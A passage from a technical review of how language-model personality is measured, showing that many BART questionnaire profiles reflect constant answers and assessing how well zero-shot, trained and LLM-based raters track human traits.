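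| Moderately Accurate | 2.58 | 2.92 | 3.50 | 3.42 | 3.00 | Indonesian, Spanish |
| Very Accurate | 2.17 | 2.83 | 4.00 | 3.83 | 3.00 | Croatian, Dutch, Hindi |

Nineteen of the thirty profiles have exactly the means and standard deviations that a constant answer produces. The six languages in the middle row must have had a constant answer, because a mean of 3.00 with a standard deviation of zero is possible only if every item scored 3. In the other 13 languages, a mixture of answers could in principle give the same means and standard deviations on all five traits, but this is extremely unlikely.

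Bleiweiss reports that Croatian, Dutch and Hindi tie for the highest neuroticism score, at 3.83. They tie because the classifier answered "Very Accurate" to every item in all three languages, and 17 of the 24 neuroticism items are not reverse-scored. Bleiweiss attributes the standard deviations of zero to the small number of items per trait, but 24 items would normally produce some variation if the answers depended on the items' content.

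Keeping only the most probable answer can turn a slight preference for one option into a complete personality profile. Suppose a classifier gives "Very Inaccurate" a probability of 21%, "Very Accurate" 19% and the other three options 20% each on every item. "Very Inaccurate" is then chosen every time, and the agreeableness score is 3.83. Averaging the options weighted by their probabilities would give 3.02. Bleiweiss reports no probabilities, so it is unclear how narrow the margins were.

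The constant answers may come from the software rather than from BART. A second table gives each language's mean and standard deviation over all 120 items. Its means agree with the trait scores for all 11 languages without a constant profile, but for only one of the 19 with a constant profile, Thai. Estonian, for example, scores 3 on every item according to the trait table, but the second table gives a standard deviation of 1.08 over the same items. The two tables cannot both describe the same answers, and the paper does not explain the difference. Whatever the cause, these 19 profiles are not evidence about culture.

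English is one of the 11, and BART's answers in English clearly depended on the items. The neuroticism mean was 2.08 with a standard deviation of only 0.41, which is possible only if at least 20 of the 24 items scored 2. BART must therefore have rated most of the ordinary items moderately inaccurate and at least three of the seven reverse-keyed items moderately accurate, which it could not have done by giving every item the same answer.

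### What the cultural clusters have in common

Bleiweiss calculated the correlations between languages from scores on the whole questionnaire, not from the trait table. One cluster contains Finnish, Croatian, Polish, Estonian and Korean, and another contains Icelandic, Russian and Ukrainian. The paper links these clusters to regional differences in personality across Eastern Europe, although Korean and Icelandic clearly don't fit.

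The strongest negative correlation, −0.98, is between Russian and Korean. In this set of scores, the published means for Russian fit "Very Inaccurate" on 119 of the 120 items, and those for Korean fit "Moderately Accurate" on 119. Reverse-keyed items score higher than the others when the classifier always disagrees and lower when it always agrees, so without the one exception in each language, the correlation would be exactly −1. With those exceptions, it is −0.98, which matches the published value.

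The other members of the clusters follow the same pattern. Each trait on this questionnaire has six subscales (facets), and Bleiweiss pools the first facet of every trait into a group of 20 items. Only three are reverse-keyed, so a high mean indicates agreement with most statements, from "Worry about things" to "Make friends easily". The means in the first cluster range from 3.65 for Finnish to 4.45 for Polish. In the second cluster they are 2.60 for Icelandic, 1.60 for Russian and 1.20 for Ukrainian. The clusters mostly separate languages in which BART tended to agree from languages in which it tended to disagree.

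This also undermines the geographical interpretation. Bleiweiss highlights Poland, Ukraine and Russia as neighbours that form a subgroup, but Polish is in the agreeing cluster, while Ukrainian and Russian are in the disagreeing one. Finland, Estonia and Russia, another subgroup Bleiweiss highlights, are also split between the two clusters.

Bleiweiss averaged BART's scores for each trait over all thirty languages and compared the five averages with those from two large international surveys of people. The correlations were −0.79 and −0.49. Bleiweiss interprets them as a fairly strong relationship between people and the model, but they are negative, so BART tended to score lower on the traits where people scored higher. With only five traits, even that conclusion is uncertain.

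Language may still affect a model's answers in more interesting ways. *AIPsychoBench*, a test of six generative models in eight languages, found that scores in other languages differed from English scores by 5% to 20.2% in 43 of 112 subcategories. Researchers need to check whether the translated options made one answer more attractive before they attribute such a gap to culture.

### The same pattern in an English test of BART

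In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) had already given BART a 120-item English questionnaire built from the same item pool. BART got the same scores as a respondent who always answers "Very Accurate": 2.17 for agreeableness, 2.83 for conscientiousness, 4.00 for extraversion, 3.83 for neuroticism and 3.00 for openness.

The standard deviations provide a second test. If a share r of a trait's items is reverse-keyed and the answer is always at one end of the scale, the standard deviation is

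4 × √(r × (1 − r)).

This gives 1.82 for agreeableness and neuroticism, 1.99 for conscientiousness, 1.73 for extraversion and 2.00 for openness. Bleiweiss reproduces the BART results with 1.82 for openness, but this is a copying error, since the original table has 2.00. All ten published numbers are therefore consistent with a constant answer.

Bleiweiss uses these results as an outside check, noting that their average over the five traits, 3.17, is close to the new English average of 3.28. But under the scoring key, answering "Very Accurate" to every statement also gives an average of 3.17. The two English profiles differ widely on individual traits, with neuroticism at 3.83 in one and 2.08 in the other. Both studies used a large BART model trained on the same NLI dataset, but their prompts differed. Jiang and colleagues put the statement and all five options into the premise, the text that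 BART classified, which may have made it harder for BART to choose between the options.

Jiang and colleagues warn that a model which always gives the same answer will have a large spread of scores, because the key reverses some of the scores. They count only models with a human-like spread as having a stable personality. BART does not meet this criterion, and they did not claim that it has a personality.

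But a constant answer can pass this check if it is moderate. Always choosing "Moderately Accurate" halves the standard deviations, to between 0.87 and 1.00. Jiang and colleagues compare models with human averages of between 0.99 and 1.06, so a model could ignore every item and still look about as consistent as a person.

BART also answered a longer version of the questionnaire, with about a thousand items. Extraversion fell from 4.00 to 3.28 and agreeableness rose from 2.17 to 2.92. The standard deviations, between 1.90 and 2.00, are what BART would produce by answering only at the two ends of the scale. A different balance of ordinary and reverse-keyed items could explain all of the large change in the profile.

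Johnson deliberately left the short questionnaire unbalanced. Balancing each scale would have made its items less consistent with one another, and Johnson saw little convincing evidence that a tendency to agree matters much in people. For an NLI model, however, the imbalance is a serious problem. Always answering "Very Accurate" puts extraversion 1.83 points above agreeableness on the 120-item version, compared with only 0.80 points on the 300-item version, which is closer to balanced.

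### Fixed preferences in the scores of free replies

The same fault is harder to detect when a classifier rates free replies. Giving every questionnaire item the same answer leaves a recognisable pattern because the scoring key reverses some items. Free replies have no reversed items, so a preference for one label moves every score in the same direction.

Suppose a classifier always favours "agreeableness" over "antagonism" by one logit. The score of a neutral reply, such as the earlier one about the weather, would then rise to 3.92. If a study used this classifier to score ten models, all ten might appear warm and cooperative, and readers might mistake the classifier's bias for a trait the models share.

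Stable scores can be misleading. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) tested 13 small generative models on two personality questionnaires while varying the instructions, the option symbols, and the wording of both the items and the descriptions of the persona to imitate. Certain changes barely affected some small models, which the team attributes to a failure to process that part of the prompt rather than to robustness. In most models, changing the instructions and option symbols shifted the answers more than rewording the items or persona descriptions did. Even in the largest models, with 14 billion parameters, such supposedly irrelevant changes explained more of the variation on some items than the choice of persona did.

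### Simple checks

The easiest check for a questionnaire is the constant-answer baseline. It takes only the key and five short calculations per trait, one for each option, and would have revealed the 19 profiles before publication. Near matches also deserve attention. In the trait table, BART's Russian scores are those of answering "Very Inaccurate" to every item, except that conscientiousness differs by an amount that a single changed answer explains. For free replies, the equivalent check is to score texts unrelated to personality, such as recipes or bus timetables. If these average 3.9 for agreeableness, a subject model that scores 4.0 is barely above the baseline.

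Researchers can also shuffle a model's questionnaire answers. They keep its 24 answers for a trait, assign them to the items at random and score them again with the same key. Suppose a model calls all 17 ordinary neuroticism items moderately inaccurate and all seven reverse-keyed ones moderately accurate. Its score is 2.00, and shuffling raises it to 2.83 on average, because the answers no longer match the items they were given for. A model that always answers "Very Inaccurate" scores 2.17 before and after shuffling.

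With free replies, researchers pool the scored replies to each prompt, reassign them at random among the subject models and recalculate the profiles, perhaps a thousand times. If the real differences between models are no larger than the shuffled ones, chance could explain them. Shuffling does not change the average over all models, so it cannot show whether a high average comes from the classifier or from a tendency that the models share. The unrelated texts help distinguish these two explanations.

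Averages can hide a constant answer, so studies should publish the answer to every item, preferably with the probabilities of all the options. Pellert and colleagues provide their models' answer distributions. Bleiweiss published means and standard deviations, which show the pattern but not why the two tables disagree. Studies that score free replies should publish each reply with its raw logits for every label.

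The last check compares ordinary items with reverse-keyed ones. If a model's answers depend on the content, its average answer to the two kinds should fall on opposite sides of 3, unless it is near the middle on that trait. Meyer and colleagues found the opposite tendency across 56 generative models. The comparison also gives a corrected score. With a for the average answer to ordinary items and b for the average answer to reverse-keyed items, both before reversal,

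score = 3 + (a − b) / 2.

If a model gives the same answer to every item, a and b are equal, so it scores 3 on every trait, and all 19 profiles become flat. The model that scored 2.00 for neuroticism has a = 2 and b = 4, and still scores 2. The correction gives both kinds of item equal weight, which makes it noisy for a trait like extraversion, where only six of the 24 items are reverse-keyed.

A researcher who rates free replies can check the classifier for bias with a pair of opposite texts, such as one about loving parties and hating solitude and another about hating parties and loving solitude. An unbiased classifier should score them about equally far above and below the midpoint of 3. If they score 4.8 and 3.6, the classifier can tell them apart but is biased towards extraversion, and it would score even a recluse's reply as mildly sociable.

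## How well zero-shot scores match the traits of human writers

Researchers can test whether a classifier detects personality by comparing the scores it gives people's writing with those people's answers to a personality questionnaire. This is a better test than checking for constant answers and label bias. Those checks can reveal a broken classifier, but passing them doesn't show that a classifier detects personality.

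### What agreement with a questionnaire measures

Studies usually report the Pearson correlation r between the two sets of scores. It is 1 if they rise together in a perfectly straight line and 0 if they have no linear relationship. To see what a value means in practice, imagine picking two writers at random. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the chance that the classifier puts the two in the same order as the questionnaire is

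1/2 + arcsin(r) / π.

With r = 0.3 the chance is 60%, and with r = 0.5 it is 67%. Guessing gives 50%.

The correlation combines two steps, because the writer has to express the trait in the text and the classifier has to detect it there. If the classifier has no other clue to the trait, then

r(questionnaire, score) = r(questionnaire, expression) × r(expression, score).

Suppose the traits people express in an essay correlate at 0.35 with their questionnaire answers, and the classifier's scores correlate at 0.8 with those expressed traits. The scores then correlate at only 0.28 with the questionnaire answers, even though the classifier measures the expressed traits well.

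In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Chawota, Speer and colleagues (2026) scored a large sample of answers to open questions about personality. Zero-shot language models agreed least with the writers' self-reports and fine-tuned models agreed most, though every method showed some validity. When the team trained models to predict direct ratings of the answers instead of self-reports, the average correlation was 0.83. Agreement with direct ratings matters more when the subject is a language model, because it has no self-report that researchers trust. But a zero-shot classifier may match such ratings less closely than these trained models did.

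Errors in the questionnaire also lower the correlation. Even a perfect measure of a trait should correlate with a questionnaire no higher than the square root of the questionnaire's reliability. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used the BFI-10, which has only two items per trait. Cronbach's alpha ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness, so the highest correlations to expect for those traits are about 0.65 and 0.83. These limits are rough because alpha can understate the reliability of such short scales.

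A high correlation can be misleading too. People who like to appear organised may do so in both the questionnaire and the essay, so the two would agree even if neither were accurate. A classifier may also base its score for a trait on the writer's age or job.

### Zero-shot classifiers on other tasks

*BTZSC* compares 38 models on 22 English datasets that cover sentiment, topic, intent (what a user wants, such as help with a bank card) and emotion, but not personality. The main measure is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label, so a classifier can't do well by always choosing the most common label.

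The benchmark includes embedding models and rerankers as well as entailment classifiers and generative language models. Embedding models turn the text and each label into lists of numbers and choose the label whose list is most similar to the text's. Rerankers were built to sort search results, and here they score how relevant each label is to the text. The table shows the best model of each of the four types, plus the BART model that many personality studies use.

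| Model | Sentiment | Topic | Intent | Emotion | All datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART (entailment) | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| DeBERTa, large (entailment) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| GTE, large (embedding) | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-Nemo (language model) | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-Reranker-8B (reranker) | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

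The best reranker has 8 billion parameters, compared with about 300 million for a typical entailment classifier. Size doesn't explain the whole gap, since a reranker with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.61, slightly above the best entailment classifier. The largest language model in the test had 12 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading models.

No model scored above 0.51 on emotion, the hardest task, and a single text usually reveals less about a trait than about an emotion. The benchmark also gives each text only one correct label, so it can't show whether a reply that scores 4 expresses more of a trait than one that scores 3.

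Most validation studies of personality scoring use generative language models, and their results may not hold for entailment classifiers. The best language model in the table does much better than BART overall but worse on emotion, so it isn't obvious which would detect traits better.

For direct evidence that their entailment method works, Karra and colleagues cite a 2020 exploration by Derek Mracek. Mracek classified people's written answers to a questionnaire and, according to Karra and colleagues, found a strong positive relationship between the classifier's scores and the people's self-report scores. Karra and colleagues give no correlation or sample size. Even a strong result would apply only to a favourable case, in which people write directly about the trait.

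### Correlations with self-reported traits

Early tests of language models gave modest but promising results. *Systematic Evaluation of GPT-3 for Zero-Shot Personality Estimation* (V Ganesan, Lal and colleagues) tested GPT-3 on Facebook posts from 202 people. GPT-3 came fairly close to a trained model at broad classification when the prompt explained the trait, but it did worse when choosing among three levels. *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (Peters and Matz, 2023) tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could infer the Big Five from Facebook statuses. Correlations with self-reports ranged from 0.22 to 0.33, with an average of 0.29.

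Results have not improved steadily with newer models. Harbison and Goel tested language models on three kinds of text, and Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score transcripts of interviews with 518 people. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hold 20 short conversations with each of 33 people, then used a language model to score the transcripts. The table shows the correlations with self-reports, all obtained without training on labelled examples. Harbison and Goel used high and low labels, while the other two studies used numerical scores.

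| Text | Rater | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,468 essays | GPT-5.4 mini | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 226 student introductions | GPT-4o mini | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.23 | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| 164 Facebook statuses | GPT-4o | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| 518 interviews | GPT-5 mini | −0.03 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
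| 33 sets of conversations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The essays provide the strongest evidence, because the sample is large and all five correlations are statistically significant. The Facebook row probably makes the match look stronger than it is, because it shows the setup with the clearest results. Across all models, prompts and traits, only 4 of the 50 Facebook correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce two or three.

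The conversations produced the highest correlations, but with only 33 people the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.30 to 0.77 for extraversion and 0.04 to 0.64 for agreeableness. Matšenas and colleagues call the conversation and questionnaire scores equivalent for three traits because the averages did not differ significantly. As they partly acknowledge, a sample this small could easily have missed a real difference.

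An earlier study of the same interviews, *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?*, tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a Llama model and a DeepSeek model. The highest correlation was 0.25, for conscientiousness, and no other trait exceeded 0.15. The two studies share their data and several authors, so neither independently confirms the other. The earlier study also shows that high reliability is little evidence of validity. When the team repeated the scoring with GPT-4o Mini, agreement between runs ranged from 0.81 to 1.00 across the traits, where 1 means identical scores.

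*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) reached a much more favourable conclusion. Seven commercial language models scored spontaneous streams of thought in one sample and daily video diaries in another, from more than 160 people in total. The scores agreed with people's self-reports at a level comparable to or better than established benchmarks, such as how well ratings by others agree with self-reports. Averaging the scores of all seven models worked best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which is evidence that they captured more than how people answer questionnaires.

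*Say what's on your mind*, a University of Michigan news release about the study, suggests that AI may understand people better than their close family and friends do. It later notes that the study did not test the models against friends or family. The comparison relies on benchmarks from other research.

### A high correlation with a possible shortcut

Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on 80% of the interviews and tested it on the rest. In the better of two runs, the correlation was 0.72 for conscientiousness and 0.63 for agreeableness. They conclude that language models contain signals about personality but need training to turn those signals into accurate scores.

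The trained model may have learned to predict group averages without detecting any individual's personality. The interviews came from five earlier studies of firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, people recovering from injury or trauma, first-year students and adults from the community. Each study had its own questions. If the groups had different average trait scores, a model could work out which group a person belonged to and predict that group's average.

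Two details fit this explanation. First, the self-reports for the two best-predicted traits look unusual, with averages of 2.74 for conscientiousness and 2.63 for agreeableness and standard deviations of 1.30 and 1.13. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives human averages of 3.55 and 3.66 on a longer version of the questionnaire, with standard deviations of about 0.7. Large differences between the groups could produce such a wide spread. Second, a simpler model predicted conscientiousness better after training on 82 interviews (r = 0.58) than on 414 (r = 0.48). A few dozen examples are enough to learn to tell a firefighter's interview from a student's, though Zhu and colleagues suggest that the simpler model's settings may explain the pattern.

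Correlations within each group would settle the question, but the published ones pool all five groups. Group differences could also make zero-shot models look worse than they are, because a story about a fire doesn't show how firefighters tend to fill in the BFI-10.

### Why the results differ

Text length explains some of the variation. In the earlier interview study, GPT-4o Mini's correlations were below 0.06 for most traits when it received about 100 words. With about 1,000 words, they rose to 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness, and full transcripts did no better. The Facebook statuses in Harbison and Goel's study averaged only 17 words, compared with 89 for the introductions and 672 for the essays. But the interviews averaged nearly 3,000 words and still produced lower correlations than the essays on all five traits.

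The assigned topic may matter more. Chawota and colleagues found that questions designed to bring out a trait worked better than generic ones because the answers contained more relevant information. Matšenas and colleagues asked four questions for each trait, including whether people would rather be alone or call a friend after an exhausting day, and the answer to that is nearly a questionnaire response. In the student introductions, which followed a template covering hobbies, courses and location, the models detected only extraversion with any consistency.

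Peters, Cerf and Matz varied GPT-4's role in an experiment that Di Cursi and colleagues summarise. About 600 people chatted with the model, which then estimated their traits. Average correlations were about 0.44 to 0.45 when its task was to assess personality, and lowest when it acted as an ordinary assistant.

Asking questions that invite people to express a trait does not always produce accurate scores for it. Zhu and colleagues' interviews included questions about stress and coping, yet the correlation for neuroticism was −0.03. The video diaries may have been more revealing. *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, a follow-up that applies Wright and colleagues' method to symptoms of mental illness, asked people each day to describe the most significant event, how they behaved and how they felt. Each entry had only about 120 words,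 but many days of behaviour may reveal more about a trait than one long interview.

Some of the disagreement is only a matter of arithmetic. Harbison and Goel reduced both the self-reports and the model's judgments to "high" or "low", which discards information. If two normally distributed scores have a correlation of r and researchers split both in the middle, the correlation between the labels is

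(2/π) × arcsin(r).

A correlation of 0.30 shrinks to 0.19. If we reverse this shrinkage, the essay correlations of 0.15 to 0.22 for the first four traits in the table correspond to about 0.23 to 0.34 for numerical scores. That is almost the same as Peters and Matz's range of 0.22 to 0.33. Piastra and Catellani's study, again summarised by Di Cursi and colleagues, found similar results when GPT-4 gave numerical scores to the same essays and to another dataset, with the best correlations between 0.25 and 0.29.

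It is reasonable to expect zero-shot scores to correlate with writers' traits at roughly 0.2 to 0.35 when there is enough text and it is ordinary writing, not answers to questions about a trait. A classifier with that correlation would rank two random writers correctly 56% to 61% of the time.

### One-sided predictions

The conversion above leaves out neuroticism because GPT-5.4 mini did not split the essays anywhere near the middle. The published figures make it possible to work out how far off it was. Harbison and Goel report both the correlation between the labels and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. Almost exactly half of the essay writers are labelled high in neuroticism. In that case, if the classifier labels a share q of them as high,

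kappa / correlation = 2 × √(q × (1 − q)).

For neuroticism, kappa was 0.044 and the correlation was 0.115, a ratio of 0.38. So q was about 0.04 or 0.96, which means the model gave the same label to about 96% of the writers. Which label it was can't be determined from kappa and the correlation. When writers are evenly divided between the two labels, accuracy is (1 + kappa) / 2, which is 52% here. For conscientiousness, kappa and the correlation were both 0.220, so the model used the two labels about equally often and was right 61% of the time.

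A classifier that favours one answer can appear accurate when most texts have that label. Di Cursi and colleagues used 14,221 Reddit texts, of which only 2,667 had authors labelled as agreeable. A program that always answered "absent" would be right 81% of the time without identifying any agreeable writers. They therefore required an F1 score of at least 0.5 for both answers. Only 13 of their 135 experiments met this standard, and most of those involved agreeableness or openness. The most balanced result came from Mistral, a small open-weight model, which scored about 0.6 on both answers for agreeableness in Facebook posts.

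The threshold for labeling Reddit users "agreeable" was deliberately high, to pick out people with strong traits. A lower threshold would have changed every model's accuracy, even with the same predictions. The prompts also differed in their instructions. The short prompt told the open-weight models to evaluate "the content of the text, not the person", but the correct answers came from the person's questionnaire. A model that correctly rated a warm post as agreeable would therefore have been marked wrong if the writer was generally disagreeable.

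### Positivity bias

The errors often favour desirable traits. In a 2024 study, 155 Czech adults each wrote a cover letter, a holiday letter, a complaint and an apology, and ChatGPT rated their traits as low, medium or high. According to Di Cursi and colleagues' summary, ChatGPT showed a positivity bias on all five traits, often choosing "high" and rarely "low". The Czech team considered ChatGPT competitive with human raters, but Di Cursi and colleagues concluded from the results that the raters and the participants' partners did better. V Ganesan and colleagues found a similar tendency in GPT-3, which often predicted high openness and low neuroticism.

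The choice of texts may have contributed. People write cover letters to look conscientious and apologies to sound agreeable, so a rater who takes them at face value will overestimate both traits.

The interview study found the same pattern on a larger scale. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, the models put nearly 300 more people in the "high" group than the roughly 100 whose self-reports placed them there. Self-reported scores for these two traits were unusually low in this sample, so the figure may exaggerate the bias. In a sample with more typical scores, more people would belong in the "high" group by self-report.

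A positivity bias is easy to miss in studies that report only correlations. Suppose four writers score 2, 3, 3 and 4 for agreeableness on a questionnaire, and a classifier gives them 3, 4, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1 and the ranking is correct, but every score is one point too high. Validation studies should report the average error in each direction as well as the correlation.

### From human writing to model replies

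Even a classifier that worked well on people might fail on language models. Chat assistants tend to be polite, positive and careful to qualify what they say, and their replies vary less than the writing of different people does.

Words that signal a trait in human writing can lose that meaning in an assistant's replies. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that extraverted people may use more social and positive words, and open people more abstract or creative language. Positive words therefore help to separate extraverts from introverts in human writing. But an assistant trained to be friendly uses them in nearly every reply, so a classifier that relies on them could score all assistants as extraverted. Positivity bias would also raise the scores, and validation on human writers can't separate its effect from that of the assistant's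 politeness.

Topics are another clue that may not transfer to chatbots. Harbison and Goel masked most topical and demographic words in the essays, leaving mainly function words, emotional terms and words about thinking. The correlation for conscientiousness fell from 0.22 to 0.12, so about half of it depended on the masked words. The correlation for agreeableness barely changed, at 0.15. The essay writers chose their own topics, so someone who writes about finishing an assignment early reveals something about themselves, while a chatbot writes about assignments because a user asked. A classifier may therefore rate a chatbot as conscientious because it produced a tidy revision timetable on request.

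The uniformity of the replies also makes the task harder. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each completed the BFI 20 times. Their average scores ranged from 4.24 to 4.27 for agreeableness and from 4.58 to 4.69 for openness. Among people, the standard deviations were 0.72 and 0.66, respectively. These questionnaire scores have the problems described earlier, but they suggest that a classifier would have to detect much smaller differences between models than between people.

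A narrower range lowers the correlation even if the classifier's errors stay the same size. If u is the spread of the trait among the new texts divided by its spread in the original sample, a correlation of r becomes

r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²).

A correlation of 0.4 falls to 0.11 when the spread shrinks to a quarter of its original size. The classifier would then put two random texts in the right order 54% of the time, down from 63%. Averaging many replies from each model reduces random errors, but not errors that affect all of a model's replies.

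Model replies may be easier to score in other ways. Researchers can ask a model as many questions about a trait as they like, and Chawota and colleagues' results suggest that relevant questions matter a great deal. The correlations for human writing are also low partly because people don't write down everything they feel. A study that only describes a model's replies doesn't need to infer anything beyond them, so its scores could be more accurate than a correlation of 0.3 suggests.

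Researchers could use the essay collection to test part of the problem. They could have a language model rewrite each essay in the voice of a chat assistant, keeping the events and opinions, and then compare the classifier's scores for both versions with the writers' questionnaire scores. If the correlation were much lower for the rewritten essays, the classifier must have relied on features of human style that assistants lack. If the correlation stayed about the same but every agreeableness score rose, the assistant's manner would be inflating those scores. Human readers would need to check a sample of the rewritten essays, because a polite rewrite can easily remove a complaint that revealed the writer's personality.

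## Trained classifiers and language-model raters as alternatives

Trained classifiers and language-model raters both use more information than the labels given to an entailment classifier. A trained classifier learns from texts by people whose traits researchers have recorded, and a language-model rater follows written instructions.

| Rater | What it needs besides the reply | Procedure | Output | Typical failure |
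|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment classifier | Labels and a template | Tests whether the reply entails each label | Probabilities | Score depends on the label's wording |
| Trained classifier | Labelled texts, used in training | Applies patterns learned from those texts | A probability or number per trait | Patterns do not hold for chatbot prose |
| Language-model rater | Instructions, often with definitions | Generates a score, sometimes after listing evidence | A number, with reasons if requested | Leniency, and new scores when the model is replaced |

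### Classifiers trained on Facebook posts

Hilliard, Munoz and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, wrote 50 sentence openings and had each of 27 models complete every opening 1,000 times. Half of the openings covered common job interview topics, such as strengths and weaknesses or coping with pressure, and the other half were each meant to bring out one of the Big Five personality traits.

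The team scored the answers with five classifiers, one per trait, which it trained on myPersonality, a collection of Facebook statuses with a yes-or-no label for each trait. Each trait's score was its classifier's probability of "yes", except that emotional stability was 1 minus the probability of neuroticism. The table gives some of the averages as percentages.

| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Emotional stability |
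|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.8 | 51.5 | 45.3 | 83.5 | 51.3 |
| GPT-2-XL | 42.0 | 44.7 | 42.3 | 62.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 45.2 | 47.8 | 46.8 | 66.4 | 41.9 |
| Llama 2 70B, base | 44.9 | 47.8 | 46.5 | 66.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat | 48.5 | 50.0 | 45.7 | 64.1 | 44.6 |
| Llama 2 70B, chat | 49.0 | 50.5 | 45.0 | 64.3 | 46.2 |

These averages do not support Hilliard and colleagues' summary of their results as high openness and low extraversion. Agreeableness is the highest-scoring trait in all 27 models. Openness exceeds 50% only in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and extraversion is the lowest-scoring trait in only five models.

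They also report that openness and conscientiousness rise with model size. Within the Llama 2 family, though, a tenfold increase in size changes openness by half a point at most, while chat training adds three to four points. The larger models in the sample tend to be newer, and more of them have had chat training, which could produce the correlation with size.

The classifiers' own F1 scores were 86% for openness, 70% for agreeableness, 64% for extraversion, 63% for conscientiousness and 56% for neuroticism. These beat an older method, but they may not beat guessing. If a share p of the texts has the label "yes", a program that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of

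2p / (1 + p).

That program would match the F1 scores of all five classifiers if 75% of the texts had the label for openness, 54% for agreeableness, 47% for extraversion, 46% for conscientiousness and 38% for neuroticism. None of these shares would be unusual, so the classifiers could have these scores even if they learned very little.

### A correction that can hide the effect of a prompt

Hilliard and colleagues tried to remove the influence of the opening by scoring it separately:

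adjusted score = p(reply) − p(opening) + 0.5.

An adjusted score of 0.5 means that the reply scored the same as its opening. The adjusted score can range from −0.5 to 1.5 and is no longer a probability, so an average of 42% for openness does not mean a 42% chance that the writer is open. The paper lists one fine-tuned model's agreeableness as "100.00+%".

The correction also undermines one of the main conclusions, that models, unlike people, do not respond to questions designed to activate a trait. Suppose an ordinary opening scores 0.5 for extraversion and its reply 0.6, while an opening about parties scores 0.8 and its reply 0.9. The second reply scores much higher than the first, yet both get an adjusted score of 0.6. An opening designed to activate a trait is likely to score high on that trait, so the subtraction removes much of the effect the team was looking for.

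### What labelled data repairs

Training a classifier on labelled texts solves the problem of words like "closeness". The classifier learns "openness" from the posts of people labelled as open, so the everyday meaning of the word has no influence. It also needs no template, and researchers can measure its accuracy on posts kept out of training.

Training does not turn a probability into an amount, because the myPersonality labels, like NLI data, record only yes or no.

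Applying the classifiers to model prose instead of Facebook statuses creates a new problem. In one Llama 2 answer, the words "enjoy" and "challenging" did much to raise the conscientiousness score. A Facebook user who writes about enjoying a challenge may be conscientious. The same words may be weaker evidence in an interview answer, where nearly everyone claims to enjoy a challenge, and a language model has been trained on thousands of such answers. Hilliard and colleagues tested their classifiers on Facebook text and report no human ratings of the models' replies, so the size of this problem in their scores is unknown.

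### Open questions with a language-model rater

For LMLPA, their version of the BFI, Zheng and colleagues wrote open questions about a model's writing. They turned "Is depressed, blue" into a question about the extent to which the model generates text expressing sadness, hopelessness or low energy. Five people with experience in psychology reviewed the questions, and one reviewer replaced an item on forgiveness with a question about staying kind when a user is rude.

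These questions still ask for the model's opinion of itself, so a model that answers "I never generate disrespectful text" gets a high agreeableness score whether or not the statement is true. Self-descriptions can predict behaviour poorly. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, found a correlation of only 0.12 between how verbose models said they were and how many words they wrote. The models in that study chose from fixed options, but answering an open question about one's own verbosity requires the same self-knowledge.

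Zheng and colleagues checked their raters by having three people score the same 44 GPT-4-Turbo replies from 1 to 5. BART, the entailment classifier, had five labels per trait, such as "Very Open" and "Neither Open Nor Conservative". The table shows the correlation between each rater's scores and each person's.

| Rater | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
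| Llama 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |

The people's ratings correlated with one another above 0.8, so GPT-4-Turbo agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. BART did only slightly worse, which suggests that labels naming degrees are usable with an NLI model.

The test was easy, however, because every reply had to contain a word such as "always" or "rarely", which reveals much of the answer. The correlations also combine all five traits, so differences between traits can raise them. Suppose raters give the eight neuroticism replies an average of 1.5 and the other 36 an average of 4, with independent random variation that has a standard deviation of 0.6 points. Any two raters' scores would correlate at about 0.72, even with no agreement on the order of the replies within any trait.

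Zheng and colleagues also report intraclass correlations, another measure of agreement, of 0.77 for BART, 0.79 for Llama 3 and 0.83 for GPT-4-Turbo. Each figure measures agreement among four raters, the automatic one and all three people. Half of the six pairs in each group consist of two people, so the figures understate the difference between the automatic raters.

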